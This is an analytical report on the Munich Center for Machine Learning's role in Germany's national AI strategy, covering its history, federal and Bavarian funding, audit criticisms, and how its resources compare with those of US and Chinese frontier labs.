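# The Munich Center for Machine Learning in Germany's national AI strategy

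## What is the MCML, and what role does the federal AI strategy give it?

The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) is a joint research center of Munich's two large universities, Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU) and the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Its members study machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. The MCML is one of Germany's six AI competence centers, often called "centres of excellence" in official English texts. The federal government relies on these centers for much of the research in its national AI strategy. Five of them belong to universities, while the sixth, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), is a non-profit company.

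Four professors direct the MCML, two from LMU and two from TUM. According to MCML's *Board of Directors*, the spokesperson is Thomas Seidl, who heads a database and data-mining group at LMU. Bernd Bischl, also at LMU, holds a chair in statistical learning and co-founded OpenML, a platform for open and reproducible machine learning. At TUM, Daniel Cremers works on computer vision and Daniel Rückert on AI in medicine. Both have won the Leibniz Prize, Germany's highest research honor, Cremers in 2016 and Rückert in 2025. Two managing directors, Elke Achtert at LMU and Alexandra Stang at TUM, handle administration.

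On its website, MCML (2026) divides its research into three areas: foundations of machine learning; perception, vision and natural language processing; and domain-specific machine learning, meaning methods for particular fields. Elsewhere the center counts eleven research areas, presumably a finer division of the same work.

The center's size depends on the date and on who counts as a member. In a job advertisement of May 2023, TUM (2023) counted 45 principal investigators, the senior researchers who lead groups. Albrecht's undated article on the portal Research in Bavaria, *Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML)*, reports about 60 professors and more than 330 junior researchers. MCML's *About* gives the highest figures, with more than 70 principal investigators and associates and over 350 junior members. It is also undated, but it uses a name that the research ministry dropped in 2025,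 so its figures are probably from that year or earlier. The senior ranks seem to have grown by half or more since the spring of 2023, although the later count is broader because it includes associates. The MCML's statistics page also counts "active members", meaning everyone who contributed to at least one of the center's publications in a given year, including people who joined or left during that year.

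### A project older than the strategy

On 17 May 2017, the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) published a call for competence centers that would use machine learning to analyze data automatically. A Munich project won fixed-term funding under this call. The MCML grew out of that project after a successful evaluation, according to DLR Projektträger, which manages research grants for the ministry. LMU and TUM launched the center in 2018, according to MCML's *Annual Report 2024*. The federal cabinet adopted its *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* on 15 November 2018.

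The other centers have similar histories. DLR Projektträger traces three of them wholly or partly to the 2017 call and two wholly or partly to an earlier call, of February 2013, for centers on big data:

| Center | Who runs it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| BIFOLD, Berlin | TU Berlin, with the Charité university hospital as partner | Merger in 2019 of a big-data center (2013 call) and a machine learning center (2017 call) |
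| DFKI, several sites | Non-profit company, a public-private partnership | Founded in 1988 |
| Lamarr Institute, Dortmund and Bonn | TU Dortmund, the University of Bonn and two Fraunhofer institutes | 2017 call |
| MCML, Munich | LMU and TUM | 2017 call |
| ScaDS.AI, Dresden and Leipzig | TU Dresden and Leipzig University | 2013 call |
| Tübingen AI Center | University of Tübingen, with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems | 2017 call |

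In August 2018, the MCML relied on project funding, and the cabinet had agreed only on key points for an AI strategy. The government did not yet refer to six centers. In *Rede der Bundesministerin für Bildung und Forschung, Anja Karliczek*, Karliczek (2019), the research minister, told the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in February 2019 that the government had founded four centers, in Berlin, Munich, Dortmund and Tübingen. She described their connection with the big-data centers and the DFKI as still to come. A common short version of this history gets these points wrong. For example, TUM writes in *Munich Center for Machine Learning* that the center began in August 2018 "as one of six national competence centers" and calls it a permanent research facility.

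The government can credit the strategy with enlarging the Munich center and making it permanent, but not with creating it. LMU and TUM would have had a center anyway, at least for the length of the project.

### What the government promised in 2018

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) has three equally important goals. The first is to make Germany and Europe a leading location for AI, which should protect German competitiveness. The second is to develop and use AI responsibly and for the common good. The third is to integrate AI into society ethically, legally and culturally through public debate and active policy. The government also wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a globally recognized quality mark.

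The government focused the strategy on what it called "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems, rather than "strong" AI with intellectual abilities equal to or beyond those of people. It also preferred a broad research base that could react quickly over a commitment to any single method, because it believed nobody could reliably predict which lines of AI research would succeed.

The federal government set aside €500 million in its 2019 budget for that year and the following ones, and planned to spend about €3 billion by the end of 2025. It expected business, science and the states to contribute at least the same amount. Not all of the €3 billion was new money, because part of it was to come from already planned growth in research spending, and the government acknowledged that some of the strategy's measures were under way and in the financial plan.

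The government's main promise to the centers was to develop the "existing" ones, add others, and join them into a network of at least twelve centers and application hubs. It considered and rejected one large national institute, arguing that German AI expertise and the companies that might use it are spread across the country. Some centers were to concentrate on new methods. Others were to work on the problems of particular industries, with the transfer of knowledge to companies as their core business. The government planned to attach "transfer hubs" to both kinds of center so that results would reach companies faster. The DFKI is the only one of the six later competence centers named in the passage, and the government praised it for more than 70 spin-off companies.

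The government also wanted at least 100 additional AI professorships, and pay and conditions good enough to compete with companies for staff. It planned an agreement with the states on long-term funding, with an international advisory council to evaluate the centers.

A year later, in its interim report *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (2019), the federal government listed Munich among the existing university centers and said it would double the centers' funding by 2022. An international scientific board had approved the centers' expansion plans. According to a study cited in the report, German universities had 192 AI professorships in February 2019, so the 100 promised professorships amounted to an increase of about half.

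### How the role changed between 2020 and 2025

The strategy's December 2020 update changed the most for the MCML. Earlier that year, the governing coalition's pandemic stimulus package had raised planned federal AI spending through 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion. The German Federal Government (2020) wanted the extra money to pay for supercomputers, data, stronger competence centers and hubs to connect the centers with regional business. It also committed to funding the five university centers permanently, together with the states, if the centers passed a scientific evaluation.

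In the 2020 update, the government kept its target of "at least twelve" but changed what counted toward it. In 2018 it had spoken of establishing additional centers. In 2020 it counted the six existing ones and proposed to reach twelve with application hubs that it had not yet set up. The number of competence centers has stayed at six since.

In March 2022 the German engineering association VDE (2022) asked whether Germany was on its way to leading the world in AI, and even the heads of the competence centers did not give a definite yes. Antonio Krüger of the DFKI pointed to some internationally recognized people, and Katharina Morik of the Dortmund and Bonn center to outstanding individual achievements. VDE judged that none of the new centers could claim that the German AI ecosystem had settled into a stable structure.

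The five university centers, including the MCML, passed their evaluation and have received permanent funding from the federal government and their home states since 1 July 2022, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *AI centers are the foundation of the German AI ecosystem*. Until then, the MCML had been a fixed-term project. The legal basis for the permanent funding is an agreement that the GWK, the conference in which federal and state governments settle joint research funding, adopted unanimously.

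The research ministry (BMBF) alone issued the next document, the AI Action Plan. BMBF's *Artificial Intelligence* dates its launch to 7 November 2023 and describes it as the ministry's own update to the strategy. The foreword (BMBF, 2023) begins with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released almost a year earlier, and the stream of news about new tools and risks that followed. According to the OECD policy database entry *AI Action Plan* (2026), the plan brought together more than 50 existing measures and more than 20 new ones in eleven fields of action, with over €1.6 billion for the legislative term. That sum covers all of the ministry's AI spending and doesn't show how much reached Munich. Members of parliament noted in the preface to a written question in the Bundestag that the minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, had also announced 150 additional AI professorships.

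The Action Plan seems to have changed little for the centers. They had received permanent funding, their most important gain, sixteen months earlier, and most of the plan's measures already existed. The network nonetheless adopted the plan as a point of reference. The Lamarr Institute's *The German AI Centers* describes the six centers as "at the forefront" of the plan.

In July 2025 a new government changed approach by adopting the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, a program for several key technologies, including AI. (Bavaria has had its own Hightech Agenda since 2019.) The federal program aims for Germany to generate 10 percent of its economic output with AI by 2030. It also gives the national AI centers a task that was not in the 2018 strategy. According to an outline by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a national expert platform on AI, research networks are to build high-performance AI models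 suited to European requirements, and researchers are to develop and test them at the national centers, among other places.

In May 2026, two journalists at Tagesspiegel Background, a Berlin policy news service, pointed out that Germany still had no comprehensive successor to its 2018 AI strategy. MCML's *Germany's AI Strategy* (2026), which summarizes their article, repeats the point. The journalists described the AI roadmap then about to appear under the Hightech Agenda as an important intermediate step.

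### The plan for top centers

That roadmap, the Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz Technologie-Roadmap* (2026), is the most recent statement of what the federal government wants from the MCML. The government plans to make the six competence centers, which the roadmap lists by name, more application-oriented and thereby develop them into *KI-Spitzenzentren*, or top AI centers, for both basic and application-oriented research and development. Other institutes, such as the Zuse Institute in Berlin and the CISPA center for information security in Saarland, are to complement them.

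The description still includes basic research, but all the new emphasis is on application. This changes little for the DFKI, which has worked closely with industry since 1988, but it is a real shift for the MCML, a center of university professors with a large program in foundations.

The size of the change is hard to judge because the paragraph contains no funding amount, deadline or measure of success. This is odd, given the roadmap's stated aim of planning from outcomes instead of inputs. A footnote makes every federal measure in the roadmap subject to available funds and the limits of the federal government's constitutional powers. The roadmap also describes itself as a first version to be developed further, so details may follow.

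The government asks the top centers to become more applied, but the dated targets that the roadmap attaches to them all concern models and fall under the goal on AI innovation. These targets are access to a capable base model, three AI systems for particular domains, and a frontier model. The targets for economic use fall under another goal and include at least 100 examples of successful transfer by 2028 and 4,000 AI start-ups by 2030, four times the 2025 number. For that goal, the government lists universities and research institutions as partners in general terms. It connects the top centers to economic use mainly through a separate "AI flagship" measure, which is meant to link them with providers of computing power and with large joint projects of AI developers and industrial users.

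It also treats the six centers as more of a unit than their legal form allows. The research ministry, since 2025 the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR), told Tagesspiegel Background that the network's strength lies in its "strategic cohesion". According to the DFKI, the network is a cooperation that creates no company or similar entity, and its partners have no authority to represent each other. LMU acts for the MCML in the network. The centers hold joint annual meetings and publish papers together, but nobody can direct all six toward a common product. If the government wants the MCML to do more applied work, it will have to agree on that with Munich.

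### How much applied work the MCML already does

Under *Industry Partnerships*, the MCML offers joint research projects with companies, industry internships for doctoral students, and workshops and "pitch talks" at which researchers present their work to a firm. It held pitch talks with the software company SAP in July 2026. In September 2026 it brought researchers together with representatives of the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized companies, at an event with UnternehmerTUM, an entrepreneurship center close to TUM. Its consulting unit, however, mostly serves researchers in other fields who need help with machine learning.

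The MCML's most formal link is with the appliedAI Initiative, which began at UnternehmerTUM and helps companies adopt AI. The two announced a partnership on 16 July 2024. According to appliedAI (2024), it was meant to give companies both current research and practical know-how so that they could adopt AI more easily. The division of labor is sensible, because a professor's group rarely has the time or incentive to guide a machine-tool maker through its first AI project, and appliedAI exists to do that. However, the announcement only states an intention and does not show how many companies went on to use something that came out of the MCML.

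Better evidence comes from the companies themselves. On 7 and 8 October 2026 the six centers met in Stuttgart at the Frontier AI Innovation Summit, where each presented projects that it considered to have practical impact. For the MCML, Cremers presented five:

- RobCo, in industrial robotics, from Matthias Althoff
- Ecologic Computing, in energy-efficient computing, from Gitta Kutyniok
- Portabiles, in digital health, from Björn Eskofier
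- DeepScenario and SE3 Labs, in spatial intelligence, from Cremers's own work

Althoff has co-founded another robotics company, Sitegeist Robotics. The list is respectable and spans fields in which German industry is strong, such as robotics and medical technology. Munich is also a good place to start such companies. In June 2019, appliedAI already counted 57 AI start-ups in the city, second only to Berlin's 86.

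The list does not show how much the MCML contributed to these companies. They grew out of the work of individual professors, who have university chairs, other grants and, in some cases, long careers that began before the center existed. Cremers, for example, has been at TUM since 2009. Some of these firms might well have been founded without the MCML. The center also chose the examples itself, for an event meant to display impact.

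The MCML does not publish systematic figures on transfer to industry. Its statistics page covers publications, prizes, completed dissertations, applications for doctoral places, outreach events and media appearances, but not spin-offs, patents, contracts with companies or income from industry. The closest it comes to measuring transfer is recording where doctoral students and postdocs go after they leave. This record is important because trained people are probably the most important thing a university center gives to industry. These are the statistics of an academic institution. They were reasonable for the MCML's role until 2026, but they are incomplete for a top center. If the ministry wants to know in 2030 whether applied work in Munich has grown, someone will first have to establish how much there was in 2026.

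## Who pays for the MCML, on what terms, and what does Bavaria add?

The federal government and the state of Bavaria split the cost of the MCML's basic grant of €19.6 million a year. Both describe the funding as permanent, meaning it has no end date, although parliaments still have to approve the money. Bavaria also pays for much that helps the center indirectly, including new professorships and computing power.

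### From project to permanent grant

According to *KI-Leuchtturm in Berlin* (2020), a joint press release by TU Berlin and the federal research ministry, the federal government planned to spend €64 million on the centers from 2019 to 2022, while they were still projects, and then doubled the sum. The new total of €128 million averaged €32 million a year. BIFOLD, the Berlin center, was to receive a little over €32 million across the four years. If the other four university centers divided the rest equally, the MCML had about €6 million a year, less than a third of its present grant.

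The ministry needed the states' cooperation to provide permanent funding. The states are responsible for universities, and Article 91b of the constitution allows the federal government to share the cost of research with them under joint agreements. An agreement that mainly concerns universities needs the consent of every state (Rathaus Bremen, 2026). All sixteen states therefore had to approve a program for centers in only five of them: Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Berlin, North Rhine-Westphalia and Saxony. They did so in the GWK on 13 November 2020.

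According to the GWK's *Bund und Länder stärken die Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), the five centers were to move to permanent funding on 1 January 2022 if they passed a scientific review. Under the agreement, a competence center is an association of parts of one or more universities, with one university coordinating it. Research institutes outside the universities may join.

An international panel of experts reviewed the centers in 2021, and all five passed, according to TU Dortmund's *AI Competence Center Receives Permanent Funding*. A committee of federal and state officials set the funding amounts on 17 December 2021, two weeks before the planned start. The new funding began on 1 July 2022, six months late. The centers' announcements don't explain the delay, but such a late decision made the original date hard to keep.

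### The formula and the MCML's share

The federal government pays up to €50 million a year for the five centers together. Each center has its own yearly ceiling of between €7.5 million and €12.5 million in federal money, and its home state matches what the federal government pays. A center can therefore receive at most €15 million to €25 million a year, and the average is €20 million.

| | Federal share (€ million a year) | Home state's share | Total |
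|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ceiling | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Average if all the money is used | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest ceiling | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| MCML | 9.8 | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| Tübingen AI Center | almost 10 | almost 10 | almost 20 |
| BIFOLD | 11 | 11 | 22 |

Both of the MCML's universities report its figure, TUM in *Big coup for AI research in Munich* (2022) and LMU in *Great success for AI research in Munich* (2022). The Tübingen figure is from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Permanent funding for AI competence centers in Germany*.

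The committee could have varied the grants more than it did. According to BIFOLD's *Multi-Million funding for AI research “Made In Berlin”*, all five centers receive between €19.2 million and €22 million a year from 2023, so the largest grant is only about 15 percent above the smallest. The 2021 review decided whether a center got permanent money but apparently had little influence on how much. This suited the five state governments, which each wanted a national center. The size of the MCML's grant is therefore weak evidence of how the experts ranked it.

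The centers' grants are nearly equal, but their other funding differs. According to idw's *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*, the Tübingen center was also to benefit from a private donation of €100 million, about five years of the MCML's grant. The Hector Foundation gave the money for a new institute in the European research network ELLIS, with which the center works closely.

The MCML had more than 50 research groups in 2022, so an equal split of €19.6 million a year would have given each less than €400,000, enough for a few researchers. Although the center is permanent, many of the jobs it pays for are fixed-term. It planned to use such posts to attract younger scientists. Its Thomas Bayes fellowships are temporary full professorships, and its junior research groups run for three years.

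### How permanent is the funding?

The federal and state governments both said they were ending the project model because researchers who know their center will exist in ten years can take on longer and harder problems. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then research minister, spoke of "planning certainty", according to TU Dresden's *Eins von fünf* (2022).

The GWK's announcement makes funding conditional on only one review, which the centers passed in 2021. It contains no timetable for later reviews and no procedure for a center that fails one. The GWK's *Innovation in der Hochschullehre* (2026), an agreement on university teaching that the governments concluded in 2019 and amended in July 2026, also has no end date, but its funding is subject to the federal and state parliaments providing the money. The MCML's funding very probably depends on the same condition, since no government can commit a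 future parliament's budget. Governments can also leave the GWK, and a reform planned for 2026 would set the notice period at three years.

In practice, the new status still protects the MCML quite well from budget cuts. The Federal Court of Audit reported in *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (24 September 2025) that the draft budget for 2026 required the research ministry to save €431.1 million during the year without specifying where. According to the auditors, such savings regularly fall most heavily on project funding, because the ministry has much less freedom to cut its payments to research institutions. The five AI centers now count among those institutions. As a project, the MCML would have remained in the part of the budget that the ministry cuts first.

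The disadvantage is that the money does not grow. Germany's four large non-university research organizations, including the Max Planck Society, belong to a federal-state pact that raises their grants by 3 percent a year, but the AI centers do not. The draft budget for 2026 gave the centers €50 million a year in federal money, the same as the ceiling agreed in 2020. If the MCML's €19.6 million had grown by 3 percent a year from 2023, it would have reached about €21.4 million in 2026. Because salaries rise, a fixed grant pays for fewer people each year.

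If turning the competence centers into top centers requires more money, the government will have to change the agreement or use other funds. Other funds are available, as the ministry intends to finance the Hightech Agenda Deutschland partly with €10 billion from two special funds by the end of the legislative term. But a center that used such money for applied work would probably be doing that work as a project again.

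### What the Court of Audit criticized

The Bundesrechnungshof had audited the competence centers separately. It completed its findings in November 2024 and summarized them in the 2025 report. It mainly objected to the complicated route the money takes. The states transfer whatever part of their half they pay in cash to the federal government. The coordinating university receives the grant and passes part of it on to its partners as project funding. In Munich the coordinator is presumably LMU, which acts for the MCML in the national network. If so, TUM receives its part of a permanent grant as project funding, the legal form that the reform was supposed to replace. The auditors found that different rules apply to different parts of the same center and that the partners' responsibilities are hard to separate.

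The auditors also criticized how the ministry had chosen this model. German budget rules require ministries to assess whether a program is good value for money, but the ministry did so only after concluding the agreement with the states, and it left out some possible alternatives. They doubted that the model was the most economical one or flexible enough, for example to take in new partners. Flexibility matters more under the top-center plan, because a center that moves toward application may well want new partners.

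The auditors also found that nobody has a complete overview of a center's staff and what they earn, because state budgets do not list the centers' posts separately. The centers are not legal entities in their own right, so everyone who works at one is employed by a university and thus by the state. The auditors asked the ministry to insist that the states identify the posts it pays for.

The states do not pay all of their half in money, and some count the salaries of their own staff toward it. The auditors called this opaque and said it was partly unclear whether the states were contributing anything extra. If a state counts a professor it would have employed anyway, the center's budget is larger on paper, but the center can do no more research than before. The report does not single out Bavaria, but its finding means that the MCML's €19.6 million may include some resources that Munich already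 had.

The auditors asked the ministry to examine whether the funding model and the existing centers have proved their worth, and to make each recipient's spending visible. The ministry rejected most of the criticisms across the report. The report includes no separate ministry reply on the AI centers, so it is unclear which of these findings the ministry disputes.

The government spends €50 million a year on centers whose main cost is probably people, so a list of those people is a modest request. Without one, the ministry will find it hard to tell whether a center has shifted staff from basic to applied work. None of this is a judgment on the quality of the research.

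### What Bavaria adds

Bavaria has supplemented its Hightech Agenda Bayern with what the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag, calls an AI offensive. The Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Ländermaßnahmen*, a list of state measures that accompanies the federal roadmap, is the best overview of the results. It shows the breadth of Bavaria's effort but includes no funding amounts.

Only one of the Bavarian entries is about the MCML itself, and it records joint funding by the state and the federal government. The state's half of the basic grant, about €9.8 million a year, is therefore the clearest direct contribution. The other measures reach the center through its two universities, or not at all:

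- **AI professorships.** Bavaria has created 134 across the state, with a focus on robotics, mobility, health and data science. They are spread over universities and universities of applied sciences. Those at LMU and TUM enlarge the pool from which the MCML draws its members.
- **BayernKI.** This is computing capacity for the basic needs of AI researchers at all Bavarian universities, run by computing centers near Munich and in Erlangen. MCML members can use it as university researchers.
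- **baiosphere.** A state AI agency coordinates this network of research institutions and companies, with advice from a council of independent experts. It organizes events, provides information and supports cooperation, so what it offers the MCML is mainly contacts.
- **A Bavarian foundation model.** About 70 researchers at 11 universities are developing a general-purpose, open-source AI model, with a computing cluster in Erlangen reserved for the project.

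The professorships are probably worth the most to the MCML. A professor paid by the state can bring in other grants and supervise doctoral students for decades, which no three-year research group can do. Bavaria alone created more AI professorships than the 100 the federal government promised for the whole country in 2018. The Court of Audit also warned that when the federal government supports universities permanently, the states may stop raising their own basic funding or even cut it. In AI, at least, Bavaria has added posts of its own.

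Bavaria and the federal government want somewhat different things from the center. When the permanent funding began, Mario Brandenburg, a state secretary in the federal research ministry, hoped for more knowledge transfer, more AI start-ups and stronger international links. He argued that Germany would keep its technological sovereignty only if it applied research faster and built sovereignty at the European level. Markus Blume, Bavaria's science minister, also mentioned applications in industry, mobility and care, but stressed that the MCML pools the expertise of the state's two "universities of excellence". TUM's president, Thomas Hofmann, described the permanent funding as a success for the "One Munich" strategy and a way to draw young talent to the city.

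Politicians choose such words for the occasion, so the way Bavaria has organized its programs is better evidence. Much of the state's support for companies is provided outside the MCML. The KI-Transfer Plus program pairs medium-sized firms with eight regional AI centers at Bavarian universities, and about 24 companies were to take part in the round that began in May 2026. In Augsburg, a network for AI in manufacturing has supported 39 joint research projects with more than 120 partners. In the list of state measures, both are listed under the federal program's first goal, while the MCML is under the third, along with the professorships and the foundation model.

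Bavaria thus seems to want the MCML mainly for excellent research that attracts people to Munich, while other institutions across the state help companies use AI. The federal government wants more applied work from the center itself. It also links the top centers with new AI models, a task for which Bavaria has turned to a group of 11 universities. The two funders do not openly contradict each other, and the state parliament also wants public money to cover the whole path from basic research to the market. But Bavaria pays half of the grant, employs the professors, and already has other institutions for much of the work that the federal government now wants from the MCML.

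## Can centers like the MCML build research capacity to match US and Chinese labs?

Germany can compete internationally in training AI researchers and publishing their work, and the MCML contributes a good deal to that. But the MCML has far too little computing power and money to train models like those of the frontier labs, the mostly US and Chinese companies that build the most capable general AI systems. The same is true of the five university centers combined. Whether this is a failure depends on what the government wants the centers to do, and its plans of May 2026 are not quite consistent about that.

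### People and papers

MCML (2026) lists 110 papers by its researchers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026. Of these, 94 are in the main program and 16 are at workshops, which are smaller side events. Some deal with problems that matter to companies training large models. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, for example, is about scaling up the later stages of training for image generators and similar systems. Others are about laser-scanner data or the statistics of survival times.

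Germany as a whole also publishes a lot of AI research. According to *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), from the federal government's expert commission on research and innovation (EFI), China published the most AI papers in 2024, and the EU came second, well ahead of the US. Germany published 14,415, more than any other EU country, and ranked fifth among individual countries. It is weaker in patents, with 1,709 international AI patent applications from 2020 to 2022, fewer than Japan or South Korea and far fewer than the US or China.

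In February 2026, the federal government told parliament that Germany was increasingly falling behind direct competitors in key technologies, including AI, as measured by publications and patents (Bundesregierung, 2026). This assessment is gloomier than EFI's ranking but compatible with it, since a country can hold fifth place while others grow faster.

A count of papers does not measure the ability to build frontier models. The EU publishes more papers than the US, but EFI counted only 24 notable AI models from the EU between 2023 and 2025, far fewer than from the US and clearly fewer than from China. A conference paper needs a new and sound idea, which researchers can often test on a small model, while a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, a large engineering team and enormous amounts of data. Companies also keep much of what they learn to themselves. The MCML's paper total includes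 work its members wrote with people elsewhere, and it tends to rise when the center takes in more professors.

Besides publishing, the center trains researchers. Its *Call for Fully Funded PhD Positions 2027*, open until 7 December 2026, offers doctoral posts with three years of full funding. The center also funds junior research groups led by young scientists. It now has nearly 90 principal investigators, about twice as many as in May 2023. If a basic grant of €19.6 million a year were split equally among them, each would get only about €220,000.

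The government does not know how many AI experts who train in Germany stay there. When Green members of parliament asked about those who leave for countries such as the US, Britain, Switzerland or China, the Bundesregierung (2025) replied in December 2025 that it had no data. This is a serious gap, because keeping talent in the country is a stated aim of the government's programs. The MCML's records of where people go cannot fill it, because one center does not show a national trend.

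Arrivals are better documented. From 2020 to 2024, German universities filled 20 Humboldt professorships in AI, which the ministry funds to attract leading researchers from abroad. Three federally funded AI graduate schools have supported 420 master's and doctoral students, and about 58 percent of those supported in 2024 were foreign citizens. Another program introduces researchers working abroad to German institutions, mostly through online events and short visits. It has supported 537 people, at least 23 of whom later took a longer-term job in Germany. Without figures for departures, though, nobody can tell whether Germany gains or loses researchers overall.

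In October 2026, the MCML also hosted a group of master's students from Tsinghua University in Beijing to discuss large language models, generative AI and robotics (MCML, 2026). This was a single visit, not a research partnership, and the center had hosted a similar visit by students from HEC Montréal in July.

### Computing power

AI computing resources are often measured in H100 equivalents, named after a chip that the US company Nvidia has sold since 2022. Using public data for 2025, EFI counted about 26,000 H100 equivalents in large German computing centers. The supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich presumably accounts for nearly all of them, with around 24,000. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's large computing centers and are better for comparing countries than for exact totals. In these data, the US had about six times as much computing capacity as China, and the European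 countries were orders of magnitude behind.

MCML researchers can use Bavaria's BayernKI capacity and apply for time on machines elsewhere, including JUPITER. They are due to get a new supercomputer nearby, Blue Lion, in 2027. In the AI roadmap of the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, the government lists the start of Blue Lion and a new machine in Stuttgart as its first computing milestone. It hopes the two will support the research behind industrial AI models, but does not state the size of either machine.

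The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that the largest company data center in operation, Colossus 2 in the US, had 946 megawatts for computing equipment. An H100 chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 946 megawatts could power roughly 700,000 of them, almost 30 times JUPITER's capacity. The gap is probably wider, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Even if Blue Lion were as powerful as JUPITER, the two together would have about one-fifteenth of Colossus 2's capacity, and scientists from many fields would have to share it.

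The government wants to at least quadruple Germany's capacity for AI and scientific computing by 2030. It also hopes to open one of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" in 2028. This data center would have about 100,000 H100 equivalents, or, by the same rough calculation, one-seventh of what Colossus 2 has now.

EFI has doubts about the gigafactories. Public money is to cover up to 35 percent of the initial investment, but the running costs are high, and the chips last only three to five years. Electricity, which is expensive in Germany, can make up half of a data center's operating costs. A grid connection can take up to seven years, so a site that opens in 2028 would need to have most of its connection in place already. EFI recommends building the gigafactories in stages and choosing the sites on economic grounds.

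EFI nonetheless wants the EU to provide 10 to 15 percent of the world's computing capacity within five years. The Green members of parliament, citing the European Commission, put the EU's current share of AI computing at under 5 percent, compared with 75 percent for the US and 15 percent for China. The EU's capacity would therefore have to grow at least two or three times as fast as the rest of the world's.

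### What €100 million buys

The five university centers can together receive at most €100 million a year. With the DFKI, the total for all six centers is about €120 million, according to Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation's *Schlüsseltechnologien und technologische Souveränität*.

In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $5 billion on research and training. The total comes to about $19 million a day. The yearly maximum for all five centers, €100 million (about $108 million at the 2024 exchange rate), would have paid OpenAI's computing bill for less than six days. The MCML's €19.6 million would have paid it for a little over one day.

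The comparison leaves out some of the centers' resources, since their members have other grants and use public supercomputers that do not appear in the centers' budgets. But in other ways it understates the gap, because the OpenAI figure excludes salaries, while the centers' grants pay for people as well as equipment. The OpenAI figure is also two years old, and AI investment in the US rose sharply in 2025.

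Germany's federal AI spending is also small compared with that of a leading US lab. EFI reports that the government planned roughly €5 billion for the federal AI strategy but had used only €2.8 billion for specific projects by the end of 2024. That is less than half of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024 alone. EFI adds that there are still no reliable studies of what the money achieved.

Private investment makes the biggest difference. In 2025, AI companies in the EU received about $14 billion in venture capital from the world's main investing regions, while those in the US received about $136 billion. EFI attributes the gap partly to Europe's fragmented capital market and to rules that restrict how insurers invest. Reforming the competence centers cannot change the capital market or these rules.

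### Who is supposed to train a German frontier model?

Nine of the EU's 24 notable models came from Germany, and eleven from France. Research institutions built most of the German ones, often with US partners, as TU Berlin did with Google. EFI found no such cooperation between these institutions and organizations in other EU countries. So public research in Germany can produce models that specialists take seriously, but "notable" is a much lower standard than "frontier". Teuken-7B, a publicly funded model from two Fraunhofer institutes, has 7 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), while the leading commercial models have more than 500 billion.

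Many experts consider the lack of usable data an even bigger problem for European AI than the lack of computing power. EFI reports that legal worries about the EU's data protection law delayed some German research models for months, and that the developers then released them only for research use. EFI also sees no European counterpart at present to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the companies that keep the large US data centers busy.

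The government still wants a frontier model. In the roadmap of the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, it sets four milestones for AI innovation and lists partners for each:

| Year | Milestone | Are the top centers partners? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Access to a capable base model in Germany | Yes |
| 2028 | At least three European frontier AI labs | No |
| 2029 | At least three AI systems for particular domains | Yes |
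| 2030 | A frontier model, system or tool from Germany, or from Europe with German participation | Yes |

The partners should be able to deliver the base model, because the milestone is about providing access and may not require them to match the world's best models. The domain-specific systems suit the MCML best, because the government wants them to stand out through qualities such as safety, efficiency or a new approach, and does not list size among them.

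The government puts SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, in charge of the three labs and names only universities and companies as partners. The labs are to develop their own models and run real products on a large scale, and the government intends to measure their success partly by the private capital they raise. The MCML is badly suited to that because it is an association of university groups and not a legal entity. SPRIND is better equipped because it can invest in start-ups, and in its contests it signs funding contracts an average of 14 days after the application. MCML professors could still take part through LMU and TUM or by founding a company.

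The top centers are partners for the frontier model in the 2030 milestone but not for the labs, which are the organizations most likely to build one. The government also plans to judge the model partly by its size and benchmark results, where a university center has the least to offer. But the milestone is worded loosely enough that a single good tool from a European project with German participation would meet it.

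Some of the larger steps are European. The European Commission has chosen a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source frontier model in all 24 official EU languages, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*. European countries have also agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab with companies, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The lab is due to start in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion. That is at least ten times what the five German centers can receive in a year, but only about two months of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024. It is unclear whether the German government will count the lab as one of its three.

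In Germany, SPRIND is to use a contest called Next Frontier AI to get labs started. It is looking for new model designs and training methods, such as "world models" that learn how the physical world behaves.

### One large site or many?

EFI calls public funding for AI fragmented. It wants governments to set aside narrow national interests and pool money and expertise at the EU level, and sees a special role for Germany and France in starting this. It would also like the EU to work with Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea on a third center of AI beside the US and China. It recommends that the German government fund a joint effort by European companies to develop an open-source foundation model. The EU and its members should then be regular customers, because such a model stays competitive only if someone keeps improving it.

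This is a strong argument, but it has little to do with the number of competence centers in Germany. If the government closed four of the university centers and gave all the funding to Munich, the country would lose four research sites, and the MCML would have €100 million a year but still could not train a frontier model. Concentration makes sense for projects that cost billions, but those are too expensive for a program of this size, however the government divides the money.

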